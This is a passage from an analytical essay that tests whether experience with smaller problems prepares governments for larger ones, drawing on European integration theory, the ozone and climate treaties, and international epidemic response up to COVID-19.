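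The turn to a common market is a better test. Foreign ministers began discussing it at Messina in 1955, and in March 1957 the six signed treaties in Rome that created the European Economic Community and Euratom, a body for atomic energy. Haas saw this as spillover, because people in the coal and steel industries were demanding things their community had no power to deliver. He traced Euratom partly to the coal and steel community's failure to resolve a fuel crisis.

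Some of what carried over is easy to trace. Paul-Henri Spaak, who led the negotiations, had presided over the coal and steel assembly. Pierre Uri, who drafted much of the report behind the treaty, had worked for the High Authority. The two new communities also shared the existing community's court and assembly, much as the NPT's negotiators used inspectors already at work.

Spillover played a smaller part in the choice of a general market. Monnet wanted atomic energy to be the next sector integrated, but Euratom, which was created for that purpose, achieved rather little. The Dutch foreign minister, Johan Willem Beyen, had proposed a customs union for all goods by early 1953, when the coal market had barely opened. His country depended on trade and would have wanted a customs union even without the coal and steel community.

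The governments had also become warier, and they gave the new Commission less power to act alone than the High Authority had. In 1959, as unsold coal piled up, they refused the High Authority emergency powers to limit production. The Coal and Steel Community, where the governments had practised integration, thus failed to handle its worst crisis, while the common market its staff had helped to design was doing well.

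### The empty chair

In 1965 the Commission tried the kind of package deal that Haas had described. It offered France the secure system of farm payments it badly wanted, but tied this to an independent income for the Community and more power for the European assembly. President Charles de Gaulle also disliked the majority voting due to begin in 1966. In July 1965 French ministers began a seven-month boycott of the Council, where the governments took decisions. They returned on the understanding, which the other five members never fully accepted, that no majority would overrule a state on its very important interests. In practice this gave every member a veto for nearly two decades.

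Hoffmann (1966), in *Obstinate or Obsolete*, argued that the crisis exposed a limit in the method. Governments will accept a loss on coal in return for a gain on wheat because they expect to come out ahead over time. They won't make such trades on foreign policy and defence, which he called high politics, because no gain in a lesser field makes up for losing something vital. Vague goals help with economic bargains but frighten people when the subject is high politics.

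Hoffmann also denied that governments could lose their sovereignty without noticing. Monnet's followers hoped to remove it little by little, but Hoffmann argued that sovereignty has a core, and that governments grow more watchful as they lose the powers around it. If he is right, success on small problems can make the large one harder to solve, because people can see what is coming.

The crisis mostly fits Hoffmann's argument. De Gaulle stopped the growth of common authority, but by then French farmers had too much at stake for him to leave. The main French farmers' union urged its members, who stood to lose the payments, not to vote for him in December 1965, and he failed to win the presidency in the first round. France came back a month later, and the six completed their customs union in 1968, eighteen months early.

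Haas (1976), in *Turbulent fields and the theory of regional integration*, declared theories of regional integration obsolescent, a stronger reaction to the setback than his own theory required. These theories had assumed that integration leads to a definable set of institutions, that governments will choose regional partners over outsiders when the two conflict, and that governments decide in small steps. The oil crisis of 1973 was evidence against the second assumption. Arab producers stopped selling oil to the Netherlands, and France and Britain looked after their own supplies before helping the Dutch.

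### The single market and the currency

Integration then revived. In 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled that Germany could not keep out a French liqueur merely because it contained too little alcohol by German standards. Large companies lobbied for a market without such barriers, and the Commission drew up a programme of nearly 300 measures. In 1986 the governments signed the Single European Act, which let them adopt most of these measures by majority vote. Common tariffs had left other barriers in place, and business groups, judges and officials had pushed governments to remove them, much as Haas had described.

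Spillover does not explain the timing. Ruggie and colleagues point out that Haas never said how long the process should take. Twenty slow years therefore don't refute the theory, and the revival that followed does little to confirm it. Andrew Moravcsik, who developed the rival view called liberal intergovernmentalism, gives more weight to governments' interests. These converged after 1983, when France abandoned an attempt to expand its economy alone.

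The single currency has a clearer functional link to earlier integration. When money can cross borders freely, a country cannot both hold its exchange rate steady and set its own interest rates. If it cuts rates below its neighbours', investors move their money out and the currency falls. The single market programme freed the movement of money, so governments had to choose between accepting unstable exchange rates, following Germany's central bank, and sharing a central bank.

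European governments agreed to create a single currency at Maastricht in December 1991, soon after German reunification had made France anxious to constrain Germany. Ruggie and colleagues argue that this supports Haas, because governments responded to a classic security worry by integrating further. It supports him only in part, because financial pressure narrowed governments' choices but did not determine them. Britain and Denmark belonged to the same market and felt the same pressure, but they negotiated exemptions from the currency.

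Hoffmann expected states to keep their core powers, and control of a currency does seem to be one of them, so he was wrong about where integration would stop. He also thought that any arrangement halfway between cooperating states and a new nation would be unstable and must either keep integrating or roll back. The European Union, as the Community became, has now been such an arrangement for decades.

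Ruggie and colleagues suspected in 2005 that spillover was nearly exhausted, partly because the designers of the European Central Bank had insulated it from other institutions. Five years later, Greece could no longer borrow at rates it could afford. Euro governments shared a currency but had no common way to rescue a state or its banks, so they had to build one during the crisis. In 2014 the central bank began supervising the largest banks itself. Incomplete integration had again forced governments to integrate further, but southern Europe endured years of unemployment in the process.

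### When voters take notice

Early neofunctionalists expected integration to become more controversial as it grew. They thought a wider public would take an interest and gradually transfer its expectations and loyalty to the new centre. Hooghe and Marks think they were right about the controversy, but that it mostly turned people against integration. A permissive consensus, in which the public left integration to officials, gave way to what they call a constraining dissensus. Danish voters rejected the Maastricht treaty in 1992, French and Dutch voters rejected a European constitution in 2005, and British voters chose to leave the Union in 2016.

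This led to a theory called *postfunctionalism*. *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (2009) argues that elections and referendums have made the preferences of parties and the public decisive, and that identity is critical to those preferences. Moravcsik objected that the arguments have had little effect on policy. In *What the rise of radical nationalism tells us about the debate between postfunctionalism and liberal intergovernmentalism* (2019), Hooghe and Marks replied that radical nationalism has had a marked impact on the Union. Brexit makes it hard to disagree with them, though no other member has left since. Webber (2019) finds that neither the optimistic theories nor postfunctionalism adequately explains where integration is heading.

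This backlash is a serious problem for the claim that practice on smaller problems prepares the world to govern powerful technologies. Half a century of joint work had trained officials, judges and lobbyists but had given most voters no experience of making common decisions. The method had worked partly because voters weren't paying attention. When governments finally asked for their consent, the officials' skill was of limited use.

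Unanimity becomes harder to reach as membership grows. If each state independently had a 95% chance of approving a new treaty, six states would all approve it about 74% of the time, and 27 states only about 25% of the time. Since their last major treaty came into force in 2009, EU governments have mostly looked for ways to act under existing treaties.

### Borrowing for a pandemic, then for weapons

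In July 2020 the EU's 27 governments agreed that the Commission would borrow €750 billion on their behalf to help economies recover from COVID-19, and would hand out more than half of it as grants. Germany had refused such joint debt throughout the euro crisis. Spillover helps explain the change, since a collapse in Italy would have damaged German exporters and the two countries' shared currency. But the pandemic was nobody's fault, so helping Italy in 2020 was easier to defend than helping Greece in 2010.

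The governments described the scheme as exceptional and temporary, but the Commission had to build an operation to sell large amounts of debt, and it kept that operation afterwards. In March 2025, the Commission proposed using it to finance arms. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine was then three years old, and Washington was casting doubt on its commitment to Europe. The governments adopted the plan, Security Action for Europe (SAFE), on 27 May (European Commission, *SAFE*).

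Governments wanted the money because of Russia and Washington, but earlier practice made it possible for them to agree on SAFE, a €150 billion programme, in ten weeks. They used the same emergency article of the EU treaty as in 2020, which requires neither unanimity nor the European Parliament's approval, and they didn't need a referendum. Public hostility seems to have influenced the procedure governments chose more than the result, which offers some support to both Moravcsik and his critics.

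The scheme provides long-term loans, mainly for ammunition, missiles, air defence and other equipment that states buy together. The Commission completed the first round in October 2026 by approving €5.4 billion for Hungary, as Euronews' *Brussels approves Hungary’s €5.4bn defence loan* (2026) reported. France received its first payment, €2.3 billion, on 4 December, according to the European Commission's *France receives first €2.3 billion payment under SAFE defence instrument* (2026).

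Some governments had asked for less than expected, so the Commission offered the remaining €21.3 billion in a second round. Nine states applied for about €12.1 billion of it, a quarter of that for cooperation with Ukraine (The Brussels Times' *Nine nations seek record defence funding in EU’s Security Action plan* (2026) lists them). Low demand does not necessarily show a lack of solidarity, since Germany, for example, can borrow more cheaply by itself.

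Hoffmann's distinction still holds fairly well despite these loans. National governments choose what to buy with them, own the weapons and decide whether to use them. The treaty of 1952 would have put soldiers from six countries under common command. After seventy more years of practice, EU governments share some of the financing of their armies but have not revived that plan.

### Regions with other starting conditions

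Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania had a longer history of joint administration than the six members of the coal and steel community. Under British rule they had acquired a customs union, a common currency, and shared railways, harbours, postal services and an airline. Haas's encyclopedia entry counts east Africa among the few places with truly federal institutions for some purposes. The three states gave up the common currency in 1966. In 1967 they brought most of the other shared arrangements under an East African Community, which collapsed ten years later.

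Most new industry had gone to Kenya, and Tanzania and Uganda thought their compensation was too small. Kenya also favoured private business while Tanzania was building socialism. After Idi Amin seized power in Uganda in 1971, Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, refused to meet him, so the three presidents could no longer meet as the East African Community's highest body. In 1977 the shared airline broke up and Tanzania closed its border with Kenya, and in 1978 Tanzania and Uganda went to war.

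The collapse of the first East African Community is strong evidence that running things together does not by itself create trust, although British officials had done much of the early administration. The Community's development bank survived, and the three states founded a new East African Community in 1999, again with its headquarters in Arusha.

Other regions copied Europe more deliberately. The Andean countries modelled a court on the European one, but in its first decades nearly all of its rulings concerned patents and trademarks. Central American states created a common market in 1960, and their trade with each other grew quickly until El Salvador and Honduras fought a short war in 1969 and Honduras withdrew. *Evading Smallness* notes that many poorer countries were trying to build a nation and a regional community at the same time, a difficulty that western Europe had largely been spared.

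The six had several advantages. The United States had paid for much of their recovery, backed Monnet and stationed troops in West Germany, so France did not have to rely on a coal treaty for its safety. Germany had defeated or occupied the other five during the war and then lost it, which left nationalism weak in all six. Britain, which had not been occupied, declined to join in 1951. All six were democracies with independent firms, unions and parties, the groups through which spillover is supposed to work. Haas thought closed or totalitarian elites were poorly suited to spillover, and the Soviet bloc's economic organisation never developed in the same way.

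None of these advantages was enough alone. Greece and Turkey both had American protection through NATO but still came close to war over Cyprus in 1974. Norway and Denmark had been occupied and were democracies under the same protection, yet they did not apply to join until the 1960s. One clear success is too few to show how much each condition contributed, or how much practice would have achieved without them.

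Haas himself doubted that the European pattern would repeat, and concluded in 1961 that integration elsewhere would follow its own impulses. He looked for the same process globally, in the International Labour Organization, whose members range from rich democracies to dictatorships. According to Ruggie and colleagues, he coded more than forty years of its conventions on labour standards and found few of the effects he had predicted.

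## The ozone treaty as a model for climate agreements

Environmental diplomacy includes a well-documented attempt to apply methods from one global problem to a larger one. In 1985 and 1987 governments made two treaties to protect the ozone layer, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet radiation. In 1992 they adopted a climate treaty with much the same legal form. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) helped to launch both efforts. Governments have almost ended production of the chemicals that were destroying ozone, but yearly greenhouse gas emissions have grown by more than half since 1990.

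### How the ozone treaties worked

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs, the gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that breaks down ozone. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 required governments to do little more than share research, but it gave them a regular meeting at which they could adopt protocols, which are separate treaties with specific duties. European and North American states had used the same arrangement for acid rain since 1979.

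Two months after Vienna, British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. Benedick (2005), who had led the American negotiators, told a Senate committee that most scientists at the time considered it an anomaly. Computer models predicted no worldwide loss of ozone for at least twenty years at existing emissions, and the available measurements showed less ultraviolet radiation reaching the ground than before. Certainty about the science therefore does not explain why governments succeeded with ozone.

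Under the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, industrial countries agreed to freeze their use of CFCs at 1986 levels, cut it by 20% from 1993 and by 50% from 1998. Developing countries that used little could wait ten years longer. Each government works out its figure as

consumption = production + imports − exports.

It needs only the records of a few factories and its customs service, and does not have to track millions of refrigerators.

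The protocol also restricted trade with countries that did not join. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect. Later, they also had to stop selling CFCs to non-members and importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out to keep making CFCs would lose most of its customers.

Expert panels review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. Members can then vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the schedule for any chemical already on the list. Since 1990, that majority has had to include majorities of both the richer and the poorer members. The new schedule binds everyone about six months later, and no parliament has to ratify it. Members have always reached consensus, but a government that wants to block a change knows that the others could outvote it. In 1990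 members turned the 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrial countries forward to 1996.

The ozone treaty at first offered only technical assistance, not money, under Article 10 of the original text, which is reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's *The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987). China and India stayed out. In 1990 members rewrote the article to create a fund that pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, and gave poorer countries half the seats on its governing committee. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

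The protocol's 198 parties, which include every UN member, have cut production and use of the ozone-destroying chemicals by about 99%. The ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over much of the world and 2066 over Antarctica, according to doc.surf's *Montreal Protocol*. CFCs also trap heat. A study cited in EarthSky's interview with the economist Scott Barrett found that the bans had the same effect as cutting about 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

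Some producers have cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although the worldwide ban on making it had taken full effect in 2010. Air samples from South Korea and Japan pointed to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal factories, and emissions soon fell again. As with Iraq's nuclear programme, governments' own reports had not revealed the violations, but in this case an independent network was already monitoring the air.

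### What the climate negotiators borrowed

Some of the people who worked on the ozone treaties also worked on climate. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who ran UNEP and pushed the ozone treaties through, helped set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Robert Watson, who co-chaired the ozone science panel, later chaired the IPCC. Patrick Széll, a British government lawyer, led work on the ozone treaty's procedure for members that miss their targets. He then chaired a climate group that tried to design a similar procedure, but governments never adopted it.

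The climate negotiations followed the ozone negotiations less closely in how they were organised. In December 1990 the UN General Assembly gave the climate negotiations to a committee of its own instead of UNEP, which had run the ozone negotiations, largely because developing countries wanted a forum where they had more say.

That committee finished the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in only about fifteen months, and governments signed it at Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Like the Vienna Convention, it set a general aim, arranged for research, reports and regular meetings, and left firm limits to later protocols. The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set the first such limits, committing industrial countries to cut their combined emissions of six kinds of greenhouse gas to about 5% below 1990 levels on average over 2008–2012.

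Climate negotiators copied the outline of the ozone treaties but left out much of what had made them effective. Developing countries got no limits under Kyoto, not even delayed ones, because governments had agreed in 1995 not to negotiate any. The protocol did not restrict trade with countries that had not joined. Governments also failed to agree on a voting rule for climate meetings, so the meetings have had to work by consensus. A second round of Kyoto targets, set in 2012, needed ratification by three-quarters of the members and came into force only on 31 December 2020, the day the targets expired.

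Under the Kyoto Protocol, a state that exceeded its emissions limit would have to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%. But a state could escape this penalty by leaving the treaty, and Canada, which was far above its limit, gave notice in December 2011 that it would withdraw.

| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must cut | Richer states first, poorer ones about ten years later | Industrial states only | Every state, by an amount it chooses |
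| What officials count | Production of and trade in listed chemicals | Emissions of six kinds of gas | Emissions, as each pledge defines them |
| How limits tighten | A two-thirds vote can bind everyone | States must ratify new targets | Each state makes a new pledge every five years |
| Trade limits on outsiders | Yes | No | No |

### Emissions since Kyoto

The United States, the source of about a quarter of the pollutants causing global warming, refused to ratify Kyoto (*Collective Action on Climate Change*, 2007). Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), contrasts the Senate's unanimous approval of the Montreal Protocol in 1988 with its 95–0 vote in July 1997, five months before Kyoto, against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

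As a group, the countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol kept their emissions within its limits, helped by the collapse of Soviet-era industry after 1990 and the 2008 financial crisis. Emissions elsewhere grew much faster, especially in China. World emissions rose by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

In the Paris Agreement of December 2015, governments stopped trying to negotiate each other's emissions limits. They agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and pursue 1.5°C, but each country decides what to contribute. It must submit a new pledge every five years and report on its progress, but faces no penalty for falling short. These terms brought in China and India, and allowed President Obama to accept the agreement without Senate approval. His successors could also easily reverse that decision. The United States left in November 2020,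 rejoined three months later and left again in January 2026.

Emissions growth has slowed to about 0.8% a year since 2016, and the 2025 total, 58.4 billion tonnes, was about the same as in 2024. UNEP's annual emissions gap report compares countries' pledges with what their shared goal requires. The summary of the October 2026 edition, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), concludes that the world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C of warming. To limit the peak to 1.7–1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100, countries would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035. If they keep all their pledges, emissions would fall by 11–15%. The gap in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes, more than a quarter of current emissions.

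Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports forecasts of 2.6°C of warming this century if countries keep their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies. Forecasts were 3–3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, according to Tap chi Moi truong's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. The agreement probably deserves only part of the credit for this improvement. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, but solar and wind power also grew faster than the most optimistic forecasts. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others raised theirs by 7.2 billion tonnes.

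### Who gains from acting

The most common explanation for the difference is that cutting CFCs was a much better bargain. Sunstein compares official American estimates for Montreal with estimates for Kyoto by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer:

| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| The same CFC cuts by the United States alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
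| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion |

The estimates use dollars of different years, but the differences between them are too large for this to matter much. Most of the benefit from Montreal came from preventing skin cancer deaths over more than a century. The second row is the most important for the practice claim. If the United States gained even by acting alone, it did not face a free-rider problem, and its support for Montreal is little evidence about whether it would free-ride on a harder problem.

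Carbon dioxide is different. Suppose, as an invented example, that each tonne does $100 of damage worldwide, $10 of it in one country. Acting alone, that country gains only from cuts that cost less than $10 a tonne, although the world would gain from any that cost less than $100. Sunstein adds that poorer countries expect to be especially vulnerable, while rich ones caused most of the problem. Orszag and Dinan (2008), then at the US Congressional Budget Office, agreed that a worldwide system of incentives would make cuts cheaper, but thought it was much less likely to change who benefits from the cuts.

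The Kyoto figures are more open to dispute than the Montreal ones. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, calculated that the Kyoto cuts should bring the world more benefits than costs if governments made them cheaply. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied to Sunstein that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully apply to climate change, and that far more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion. Kyoto's estimated benefit was also small partly because of a flaw in the treaty, which limited the emissions of only some countries.

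Some governments have also done more than this arithmetic predicts. Barrett notes that in February 2007 the European Union set a goal of cutting emissions to 20% below 1990 levels by 2020, without waiting for other countries. The EU met that goal.

### Few producers and ready substitutes

About twenty companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, and it could hope to sell the chemicals that replaced them. By contrast, carbon dioxide comes from power stations, vehicles, furnaces and forest clearance in every country, and some states earn most of their income from oil.

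However, the substitutes were less ready than this account suggests. DuPont had largely stopped looking for them in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and started again in 1986, when international limits seemed likely. The prospect of a treaty helped create the substitutes that later made it cheap to comply with. A firm schedule of carbon cuts might similarly have sped up the development of solar panels and batteries, though these technologies would have had to replace a much larger part of the economy.

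The protocols on sulphur and nitrogen oxides, which cause acid rain, belong to the same 1979 convention, so the same officials and largely the same governments dealt with both pollutants. In *Environmental cooperation*, Sandler (2017) contrasts the success of the 1985 Helsinki Protocol on sulphur with slower and smaller progress on nitrogen oxides. Sulphur came mainly from large power stations and smelters, and much of it fell on the country that emitted it, so a government gained a good deal from its own cuts. Nitrogen oxides also came from millions of vehicles. This suggests that the nature of the problem can matter a great deal even when experience and legal form are the same.

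### The wrong template

In a 2007 *Nature* article, quoted in Mongabay's *Kyoto Protocol is fatally flawed; replacement needed* (2007), the British academics Gwyn Prins and Steve Rayner called Kyoto "the wrong tool for the nature of the job". They argued that its designers had borrowed hastily from the treaties on ozone, acid rain and nuclear weapons, and so treated tonnes of carbon like missiles that states could count and remove on a timetable. *The Wrong Trousers* (Prins and Rayner, 2008), their longer paper, called for a radical rethink of climate policy. They wanted governments to spend much more on energy research and preferred talks among the fewer than twenty countries that produce about 80% of emissions.

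If Prins and Rayner are right, practice did harm, because diplomats who had succeeded with one method applied it to a problem it did not fit and then spent years defending the result. The economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q (2007), was unimpressed with their argument. In *Prins and Rayner on Kyoto*, he suggested that busy readers need only look at the passage in which the pair praised a meeting of sixteen large polluters convened by the United States. That meeting and its successors did not produce binding limits either, so a smaller group would probably not have been enough.

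Other critics thought Kyoto's drafters had copied too little from Montreal. *Contrasting Approaches* (Benedick, 1999) compared Montreal with the climate treaties under the heading "unlearned lessons". Barrett, in an abstract in World Economics' *Scott Barrett*, called Kyoto an example of "how not to construct a treaty". Its negotiators started with short-term targets and then looked for cheap ways to meet them. They did not settle the penalties until 2001, four years after agreeing the targets.

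These criticisms can be reconciled. The climate negotiators copied the sequence of convention and protocol and the percentage targets with deadlines, which were the easiest parts to write down. They left out the parts that constrained governments, which governments also found hardest to accept. More experienced drafters could not have solved this, because the drafters already knew how the Montreal Protocol worked.

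### Would trade limits have saved Kyoto?

In *Negotiating the next climate change treaty*, Barrett (2009) devotes a chapter to the Montreal Protocol, whose trade restrictions he considers vital. The free-rider table in the first section shows why they might be. In that table, a state gets 5 if it defects while the other cooperates, and 3 if both cooperate. If trade restrictions take 3 points from a lone defector, it gets only 2. Mutual defection still gives each state 1, because nobody is left to impose the restrictions. These are the payoffs of the assurance problem, in which a state should join once it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so.

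Montreal's drafters also made sure the restrictions would have force from the start. The protocol could take effect only after at least eleven states that together used two-thirds of the world's CFCs had ratified it. After that, a country that exported goods such as refrigerators and cars risked losing major markets by staying out. South Korea faced this risk until it joined in 1992.

On this view, Kyoto failed because it left out trade restrictions. Sunstein's figures do not refute this, because they show that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs but do not cover countries that expected less skin cancer or wanted cheap refrigerators. But trade restrictions would have been much harder to operate for carbon. Customs officers can check for a short list of chemicals, whereas making almost any product releases some carbon dioxide. Kyoto's members would also have had to restrict trade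 with the world's largest economy, and some might have refused to join on those terms. The threat of restrictions would not have changed the payoffs if members were unwilling to carry it out.

The European Union is now trying a narrower measure by itself. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement, aluminium and a few other goods have owed a charge for the carbon emitted in making them, less any carbon price already paid abroad. That gives exporting countries a reason to price carbon themselves, though China and India have objected to the scheme.

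### The ozone treaty takes on a climate problem

Companies replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not themselves destroy ozone but trap a lot of heat. By 2016 the world's use of HFCs was growing by 10–15% a year, mainly because of the ozone treaty's success. On 15 October of that year, after seven years of talks, the treaty's members adopted the Kigali Amendment to cut HFCs. They had never before controlled a chemical that does not itself destroy ozone.

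The amendment reuses nearly all of the Montreal method. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), richer countries must reduce HFCs by 85% by 2036, and poorer ones by either 80% by 2045 or 85% by 2047. The existing fund has approved $174.5 million for first-stage plans in 91 countries. Almost all members have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The US Senate approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27.

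The ozone treaty and Kyoto can be compared unusually directly on HFCs, because both covered them. Kyoto's limits did not stop the rapid growth of HFCs, and one of its schemes made matters worse. It gave factories in developing countries credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making another refrigerant. The credits were worth so much more than the destruction cost that some factories appear to have made extra refrigerant to have more HFC-23 to destroy. The ozone officials, by contrast, already knew the refrigeration companies, had technical panels that could judge which uses had substitutes, and ran a fund that poorer countries trusted.

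The ozone treaty had other advantages besides experience. American chemical companies had patented newer refrigerants and stood to profit from limits on the old ones. President Obama and President Xi had also agreed in 2013 to work on HFCs through the treaty. The Ozone Secretariat says the treaty's method suited HFCs because many of their uses already had substitutes. Still, governments could have used those substitutes and that goodwill under the climate convention, but they chose the institution that had done similar work before. The choice also owes something to what Haas called spillover, since HFCs had come into use as replacements for the chemicals the treaty phased out.

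The cuts should prevent more than 80 billion tonnes of emissions, measured as carbon dioxide, by 2050 and up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The world emits 80 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in about sixteen months, most of it carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, which the ozone treaty does not cover. The cuts will need continued money from richer countries. allAfrica reported in November 2026 that experts estimated the fund will need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029.

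## Epidemics before COVID-19 and the response to it

Between 2003 and 2016, governments and the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, dealt with SARS, H1N1 influenza and Ebola, three large epidemics that crossed borders. In 2020 many of the same organisations and officials faced COVID-19, which killed about 15 million people in its first two years by WHO's estimate. Researchers have since compared how well countries coped, which makes this case a more direct check on the value of practice than nuclear weapons or the climate.

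### SARS and the health regulations

The SARS coronavirus, which causes severe pneumonia, began infecting people in southern China in November 2002. China told WHO about the outbreak only in February 2003, and officials in Beijing hid cases until April. This broke no international reporting rules, which then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO gathered reports from doctors and the press, criticised China in public and advised people not to travel to affected cities, although its members had never clearly authorised it to do so. Health workers isolated patients and traced their contacts, and by July they had stopped the virus, after about 8,100 known cases and 774 deaths.

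In 2005 WHO's members wrote much of this improvisation into new International Health Regulations, which took effect in 2007 and bind almost every state. Officials who learn of a worrying outbreak have 48 hours to assess it. They ask whether it is serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it may spread abroad, and whether it may lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours. WHO can also act on unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them. Its director-general can declare an international emergency after consulting a committee of experts.

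SARS was only partly responsible for this. WHO members had asked for new regulations in 1995, after outbreaks of plague in India and Ebola in Zaire. The drafting had dragged on for eight years when SARS gave governments a reason to finish it and gave WHO a chance to try out the powers it wanted.

The regulations did little about the main reason governments hide outbreaks, which is fear of losing trade and travel. The Indian plague of 1994 killed only about fifty people but cost the country nearly $2 billion, as other states cancelled flights and turned away its goods. A government that reports early protects other countries at its own expense, which makes reporting a free-rider problem. Under the regulations, states are supposed to avoid needless travel bans, but they face no penalty for imposing them. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021,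 dozens of countries banned flights from southern Africa within days.

### Influenza and Ebola

Mexico and the United States promptly reported a new H1N1 influenza virus in April 2009, and within days WHO declared its first emergency under the International Health Regulations. The virus was milder than officials had feared. Rich countries had already reserved most of the vaccine, and most of the 78 million donated doses that WHO sent to 77 countries arrived after the pandemic had peaked.

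This strengthened a complaint Indonesia had made in 2007, when it stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu because foreign companies were using them to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 WHO's members agreed on a framework for influenza viruses with pandemic potential. Under the framework, laboratories share samples, and vaccine makers that receive them sign contracts with WHO. Many of these contracts promise WHO part of the maker's output in the next pandemic.

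In other respects, H1N1 was poor preparation for COVID-19. France bought 94 million doses of vaccine and used about 6 million. After the ridicule that followed, French governments let their stock of surgical masks shrink from about a billion to little more than 100 million. The United States handed out some 85 million high-filtration masks from its reserve and did not replace most of them. Britain planned mainly for another influenza pandemic, which it did not expect to be able to stop. A public inquiry concluded in 2024 that it had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

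Ebola then showed how little the regulations had achieved in poorer countries. The regulations gave states until 2012 to build the laboratories and monitoring systems needed to detect outbreaks, but only about a fifth said they had done so by then, and about a third by 2014. WHO had also roughly halved its budget for outbreaks and crises. Doctors identified Ebola in Guinea in March 2014, but WHO did not declare an emergency until August. More than 11,000 people died, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone.

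Nigeria did much better because it could use an emergency centre that its officials and foreign partners had set up to eradicate polio. When a traveller brought Ebola to Lagos, a city of well over ten million people, in July 2014, officials put one of the centre's managers in charge of the day-to-day work. The centre's staff already knew how to find people house by house. They followed almost 900 contacts and stopped the outbreak at 20 cases. This is a rare example of practice on one disease helping almost immediately with a different one.

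After the epidemic, WHO's members gave it a new emergencies programme and a contingency fund. In 2017 several governments and foundations launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for vaccines that would earn companies little profit.

### What carried over to COVID-19

The warning system worked faster in 2020 than in 2003. WHO staff spotted a notice from Wuhan's health authority on 31 December 2019, asked China about it the next day and had an answer by 3 January. But Chinese officials played down person-to-person spread until 20 January. After SARS, China had built an online system for hospitals to report unusual infections directly to Beijing, but Wuhan officials kept early cases out of it.

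WHO declared an emergency on 30 January, when it knew of 98 cases and no deaths outside China. Most governments then did little for a month. A faster alarm was of limited use because the regulations had given states practice in reporting outbreaks but much less in acting on other countries' reports.

Vaccine research shows that earlier work was useful and that stopping it did harm. Chinese and American researchers tested SARS vaccines on people in 2004 and 2005, but interest faded once the disease had gone. A team in Texas later developed another candidate but could not raise the money for human trials. Funding for coronavirus research recovered somewhat after 2012, when MERS, a deadlier relative of SARS, appeared in Saudi Arabia.

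Work on MERS carried over to the COVID-19 vaccines. American scientists had found that changing two amino acids kept the MERS virus's spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognise, and both Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech used the same change in their vaccines. Oxford researchers were already testing a MERS vaccine in people, with CEPI's support, and adapted it by swapping in a gene from the new virus. Moderna injected its first volunteer nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the genome. Much of that speed came from mRNA technology, which companies had developed largely for other purposes.

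Governments had made less progress on sharing vaccines. WHO, CEPI and the vaccine alliance Gavi set up COVAX to supply every country. It aimed to deliver two billion doses in 2021 and delivered about half that. Rich countries had again bought the early supply. By the end of the year, fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose.

### Preparedness scores and deaths

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index. Researchers used public documents to answer 140 questions about the laws, laboratories, plans and health systems of each of 195 countries. The average score was 40 out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9, and both later had some of the highest COVID-19 death rates among rich countries early in the pandemic.

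Several early studies found that countries with higher scores did not have better outcomes. In 2020 Haider and colleagues found no correlation between a country's score and how quickly it detected COVID-19 or how many people died. Aitken and colleagues found more reported cases and deaths in countries with higher scores.

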